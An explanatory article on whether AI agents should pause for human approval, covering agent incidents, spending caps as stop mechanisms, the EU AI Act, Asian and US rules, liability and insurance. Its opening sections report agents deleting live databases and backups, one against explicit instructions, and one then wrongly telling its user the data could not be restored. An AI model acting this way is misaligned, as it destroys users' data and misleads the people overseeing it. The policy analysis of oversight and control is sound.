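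Accidents have led to more specific changes. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin was using the agent at the time rather than leaving it to run overnight, but nobody had approved the deletion. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing anything.

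Amazon was both vendor and customer in a second case. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system two months earlier. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, causing a 13-hour outage of a tool customers use to track their cloud costs. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended and the same thing could have happened with any tool. It nevertheless began to require a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

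In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that an AI agent had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted both. Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

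Replit, Railway and Amazon all strengthened the protection around live data. Replit and Railway did this without adding an approval step for every command, and Amazon's review covers only access to live systems. These measures make sense if most actions are harmless and a few are disastrous. They also make long unattended runs easier to justify, because a mistake in a test database does little harm.

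Accidents do not appear to have driven many customers away. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid for AI reached 56.8% in October, up one percentage point from September, and Anthropic's share rose as well. However, adoption figures do not capture companies that keep paying for an agent but restrict what it may do. Publicly known accidents are also a biased sample, because a company that can quietly restore a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

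### Spending limits as an off-switch

A budget cap can also stop an agent that is out of control. Every step an agent takes needs another call to its model. A company can route these calls to the model provider through a gateway, a program that counts tokens and blocks further calls once the budget runs out. The agent then cannot take another step, even if no one is monitoring it.

A shared budget solves part of a problem that Reid and colleagues raised, in which someone stops a supervising agent but its subagents keep running unseen. If they all draw on the same budget, they all stop when it runs out, so nobody has to find each process and the agents don't have to cooperate.

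Finance departments may pay for such controls even when nobody would pay for them as a safety measure. In July 2026, Ramp launched a dashboard that lets companies track, allocate and control token spending across several AI providers. PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) cites Ramp's figure that its customers' token spending had risen 20.7 times since June 2025. With that growth, a company can justify a spending control by the money it saves, and the control also gives the company a way to stop its agents.

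Many companies have not reached this point. In June, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that only 26% of organizations could see the cost of running AI at scale in real time. In the VentureBeat survey, 30% of companies relied on caps built into their platforms and 25% had built gateways. Another 21% only read the logs afterwards, too late to stop runaway spending. The remaining quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which reduces the bill but does not by itself stop an agent. If each company gave only one answer, as the totals suggest, up to 46% may have had no automatic way to stop an agent.

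A cap reacts to the number of tokens, however, and harm need not take many. Suppose each step costs 25 cents and the daily limit is $200. An agent stuck in a loop stops after 800 steps, but one that deletes a database on its third step has spent 75 cents. If one step in 10,000 is destructive, the chance of at least one in a full day's budget is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^800 ≈ 7.7%

Halving the budget lowers this to about 3.9%, but only by halving the useful work too. An alarm for unusual spending does no better here, because the destructive step costs the same as any other.

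The cap can also stop an agent at a bad moment. If the billing programmer's agent has changed the date format in only half of the files when it reaches the cap, the invoices may be worse than before it started. A command the agent has already issued can keep running after that, since it no longer needs the model. Under a cap like Uber's, which applies to each tool separately, an agent in one tool keeps working after another tool has used up its budget.

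None of these limits would have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it with a single request. Railway's delay before a deletion takes effect would have given someone time to cancel it, regardless of how much the agent had spent.

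## Do regulators, courts or insurers require human checkpoints?

Almost no rule in force in December 2026 makes an AI agent wait for a person's approval. The European Union's main duty of human oversight starts in December 2027, and it mostly requires that people can understand, override and stop a system. Singapore's advice on agents is voluntary, and South Korea has put off most enforcement of its law. Courts and insurers influence checkpoints less directly, by affecting who pays for an agent's mistakes and therefore what a checkpoint is worth to the company running the agent.

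### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no special category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. Article 14 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses such as hiring and policing.

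The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The developer must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

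Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. For other high-risk systems, a person must be able to step in but does not have to approve each action.

Long unattended runs are therefore compatible with Article 14, but they need stronger safeguards, because oversight has to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Deeper delegation makes the stop button harder to build, because halting an orchestrator does not stop the system if its twenty subagents carry on. A job that stops after 200 of 400 files also may not be in a safe state.

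The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to believe the system presents a serious enough risk. The article sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee.

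None of these duties applies yet. Those for sensitive uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* notes. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

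Sixteen months is a long delay for this technology. If the length of the tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate kept doubling every four months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must also manage the dangers of their models' autonomy and use in agents. Neither duty requires a human checkpoint before an agent acts.

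When Article 14 takes effect, it may keep some agents off the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It says a developer should begin by listing everything the agent can do to the outside world. A company would need much the same list to decide where to put its checkpoints.

### A coding agent and a recruiter's agent

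Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications. An orchestrator starts one subagent to organise the CVs, another to score them, and a third to schedule interviews with the 20 best candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list eight sensitive areas and count only certain uses within each as high-risk, including recruitment in the area of employment.

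From December 2027, the recruiter must therefore be able to override the ranking or stop the run. Article 14 does not expressly require her to approve each of the 1,980 rejections, though an employer whose staff never looked at any of them would struggle to show effective oversight.

The employer can't avoid the duty by dividing the work among subagents. The European Commission lists tools that only organise CVs or schedule interviews as examples of exempt recruitment software, because they don't affect who gets the job. But its draft guidelines treat several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and they extend this principle to agents. The scoring subagent therefore makes the whole arrangement high-risk, except for any functions that are separable from it.

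The employer also cannot avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer. A system is classified as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so a ranking tool stays high-risk even when recruiters are free to ignore its rankings. The Commission also describes a high-risk background-check tool whose ratings largely determine which candidates advance, although human review is formally part of the process. A company therefore has no reason to add a token approval step just to escape the rest of the Act.

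Article 14 does not cover the billing programmer's coding agent, because software development is not one of the eight high-risk areas. The agents would not become high-risk even if her employer let twenty of them rewrite its billing code overnight and customers then received false demands for payment.

The answer could change if the employer used an agent to manage the programmers. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that a law firm uses to score associates on behaviour such as turnaround times and to allocate work based on the scores. An agent that assigned programming tasks in the same way would probably be high-risk too.

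The EU's oversight duty will therefore not cover most activity in software engineering, the field that uses agents most, nor will it cover agents that answer a shop's customers.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already gives job applicants in the EU some protection. With some exceptions, people have the right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone. Where an exception is based on consent or a contract, they can still demand that a person intervene. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so a nominal human decision afterwards is not always enough. This rule, too, concerns decisions about people, and it does not require the programmer to watch her coding agent.

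### Singapore, South Korea, the United States and finance

Outside the AI Act, the rules that bind companies and the rules that ask for approval of agents' actions are mostly different rules.

| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions |
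| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with most fines deferred | Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI | Ability to intervene, supervision and records |
| NIST's work on agent standards | No | Anyone who chooses to follow it | No compulsory checkpoint |
| US market access rule | Yes | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Automatic limits on orders |
| EU payment rules | Yes | Banks and other payment providers | The customer's confirmation of most online payments |

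Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI on January 22, 2026, as a set of guidelines, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the media and technology regulator. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. It does not recommend approval for every action, because continuous oversight of all agent work "becomes impractical at scale".

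The framework also lists signs that a checkpoint has stopped working. Reviewers who seldom reject anything, or who respond very quickly, may be approving by reflex. Claude Code's old permission prompts might have shown the first sign, since users almost always approved them. When no supervisor is available, IMDA recommends blocking the action by default. A long run can still continue if the agent can work without the blocked action, as Claude Code can.

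South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is legally binding, took effect on the same day as Singapore's launch. It focuses on "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm BKL, officials decide whether a system falls into this category by considering whether it is used in one of ten areas, including hiring and credit screening, and how serious its effects could be. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a mechanism for human intervention and supervision among the resulting duties.

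Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes South Korea's draft rules of September 2025. Companies would have to define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and roll back what it did, name a responsible manager, and keep records for five years. The rollback requirement goes further than a stop button, which would not have helped PocketOS once its database was gone.

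Enforcement is weak, however. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The fine applies to companies that fail to notify users, fail to appoint a required local representative, or disobey an official order. A company would be fined for lacking human oversight only if it ignored an order to correct this.

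The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that the ministry compares the effect of deferring fines to a regulatory moratorium in its documents.

Critics also objected that the draft treated companies using AI to hire, and banks using it to assess loans, as "users" without legal duties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. A vendor would then have to make it possible to overrule a screening agent, but the employer would have no duty under the Act to overrule it.

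In the United States, no general federal law requires a person to approve an agent's actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, asked the public in January 2026 how to make agents secure, including through human approval of consequential actions. It announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. NIST's standards are voluntary, but customers can write them into contracts, and a court may treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

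Some older financial rules cover AI agents without mentioning them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. In 2012, faulty trading software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Commission later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. Nobody could have approved those orders one at a time, so automatic limits were the only practical way to check each order before it was sent.

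European payment law requires a human checkpoint. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer must normally confirm an online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and the confirmation is tied to a specific amount and payee. A shopping agent that pays from its user's account must therefore stop for the user to confirm, unless the payment is exempt, as many under €30 are. The duty to require confirmation falls on the payment provider, so the agent's vendor cannot remove the checkpoint by changing a default.

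### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

A law that makes deployers pay for accidents can preserve a human checkpoint even if it doesn't require one. In the earlier invented example, a checkpoint cost 20 cents and prevented an average of one dollar of harm, so a company would gain by keeping it only if the company had to pay for more than a fifth of that harm.

Courts have begun to decide who bears the loss when an AI system makes a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave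 information. But a company that is responsible for its chatbot's statements would find it hard to deny responsibility for invoices its AI agent sends.

California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was at fault. A company therefore can't escape liability just because no person was overseeing the AI.

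Vendors may be liable as well as their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a rejected job applicant's claim against Workday, which makes screening software, proceed on the theory that the company had acted on behalf of the employers who used it. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but only for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position could not use the directive to recover the cost of a deleted database.

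Liability also has little effect if the victim cannot find out who is responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this with an invented case in *How to Count AIs*. A user lets an assistant speed up her home internet, and it starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI discovers that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish who is behind the one that authorised the change.

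In the checkpoint example, suppose the company owes the full loss but victims can trace the harm to it only one time in six. On average it pays about 17% of the loss, so it still gains by removing the checkpoint. Deeper delegation can make harm harder to trace, which weakens the incentive to keep people involved even where the law holds the deployer fully responsible. Good records strengthen that incentive because they make harm easier to trace.

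Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. Each action taken for the company would need a digital certificate linking it to the owners. They also want the company's own assets to be at stake, because owners cannot fully control agents that make countless decisions no person reviews. The agents would then have a reason to supervise their own subagents, since a mistake could make them lose the resources they need to reach their goals. This incentive works only if agents respond to financial losses much as companies do, which is far from certain. Even if they do, the careful supervision would come from agents, not people.

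When several companies' agents interact, a deployer may be unable to impose better checks even if it is willing to pay for them. Reid and colleagues observe that failures in these interactions can be beyond any single organisation's controls. For example, a company can put a checkpoint on its own agent's purchases, but not on the supplier's agent that sets the price.

However, full liability would not lead companies to keep every human checkpoint. If reviewers miss as many dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did, a company that pays for every accident would do better to replace the checkpoint with a more effective check. A law that only required human approval would make the company keep the ineffective checkpoint.

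### What insurers cover

Insurance can remove the incentive that liability gives a company to keep human checkpoints. Suppose the company pays the first $1,000 of each loss, its insurer pays the rest, and the premium doesn't depend on its checkpoints. The company then pays only a tenth of a $10,000 loss and gains by removing the 20-cent checkpoint. If the insurer excludes such losses, the company pays for them in full and has reason to keep the checkpoint.

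Some insurers have chosen to exclude harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for claims that arise from any use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' liability. Exclusions this broad apply equally to an agent that acts alone and one that asks for approval before every step. A company whose policy has such an exclusion has more reason to prevent accidents, but it can't regain cover by adding an approval step.

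Other insurers cover AI errors under certain conditions. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 on a policy from Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays only if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, for example, but the company bears the cost of mistakes made at the expected rate. Because coverage depends on the tool's performance, a company can meet the expected accuracy with better software or more human review.

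An insurer could also charge less if a person must approve an agent's dangerous actions, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. To set the discount, it would need to know how many claims such approvals prevent, but agents have not been widely used for long enough to produce much claims data.

### Have the rules changed any product?

The clearest effect so far has been a delay in requiring human oversight, which EU lawmakers postponed when the standards were not ready. When Anthropic changed auto mode, it treated customers differently based on their plan and how they connected to its models, not on their country's laws. Some of the administrators who got extra time to review the change may have had legal duties in mind, but Anthropic did not mention any.

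Singapore's framework includes case studies consistent with its advice. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without approval, but by default it asks for approval before editing them, running shell commands or accessing the network. Approval for edits lasts one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent within a project. It explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one. X0PA, which makes recruitment software, has humans approve shortlisting and final selection.

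IMDA presents both as examples of good practice and does not claim that either company changed its product because of the framework. The examples show that companies can keep checkpoints in commercial products without a binding rule from Singapore. But Tencent lets users relax the defaults, so the case study doesn't show how many people still see the prompts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without access for users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. European law is a plausible reason for the delay, but OpenAI said only that it was still working on access. OpenAI withheld the whole product from these users rather than offering them a version with more human checkpoints.

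Outsiders would not see some effects. A vendor can abandon a feature before announcing it, and companies that sell hiring software may already be designing controls for December 2027. But no such duty is pending in the market for coding agents, where vendors removed the most checkpoints in 2026.

### Should the law require approval?

Critics of Article 14 doubt that human oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Walter's complaint that too many people treat it as "a panacea". Reviewers don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always tell how the model reached its result. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that oversight works.

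The Commission's examples include a ride-hailing platform where human oversight is only nominal. People formally supervise the system that sets drivers' pay, but appeals rarely change the outcome. Requiring human approval could make this worse by shifting blame to the employee who gave it. Evidence that people approve by habit supports the critics' case against frequent, routine approvals, but it is weaker evidence against requiring a few important ones.

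The opposite view is that competition will remove checkpoints unless the law requires them. Suppose two vendors each earn $100 million a year, and a vendor that drops a checkpoint takes $20 million of sales from a rival that keeps it. Each earns more by dropping the checkpoint, whatever the other does. Once both have dropped it, each earns $100 million again, and outsiders bear any extra harm. A law requiring both to keep the checkpoint would remove the advantage of dropping it first.

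This argument holds only if the checkpoint prevented enough harm to justify its burden. Anthropic's evidence suggests that ordinary permission prompts prevented little harm, so a law that preserved them would have protected outsiders less than the classifier that replaced them. A mandate is easier to justify when a single action can do lasting harm to someone else and such actions are rare enough for a person to consider each one. The EU's payment rules, its two-person check on biometric matches and Singapore's advice on irreversible actions roughly follow this pattern.

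Even then, a person who confirms forty payments a day may stop reading the amounts. A regulator could guard against this by requiring companies to plant known errors among the requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and to show that their checks catch a minimum share of them. Companies could then choose whether a person or a program does the checking. Singapore already recommends regular audits of human oversight, but its advice is voluntary and sets no minimum.
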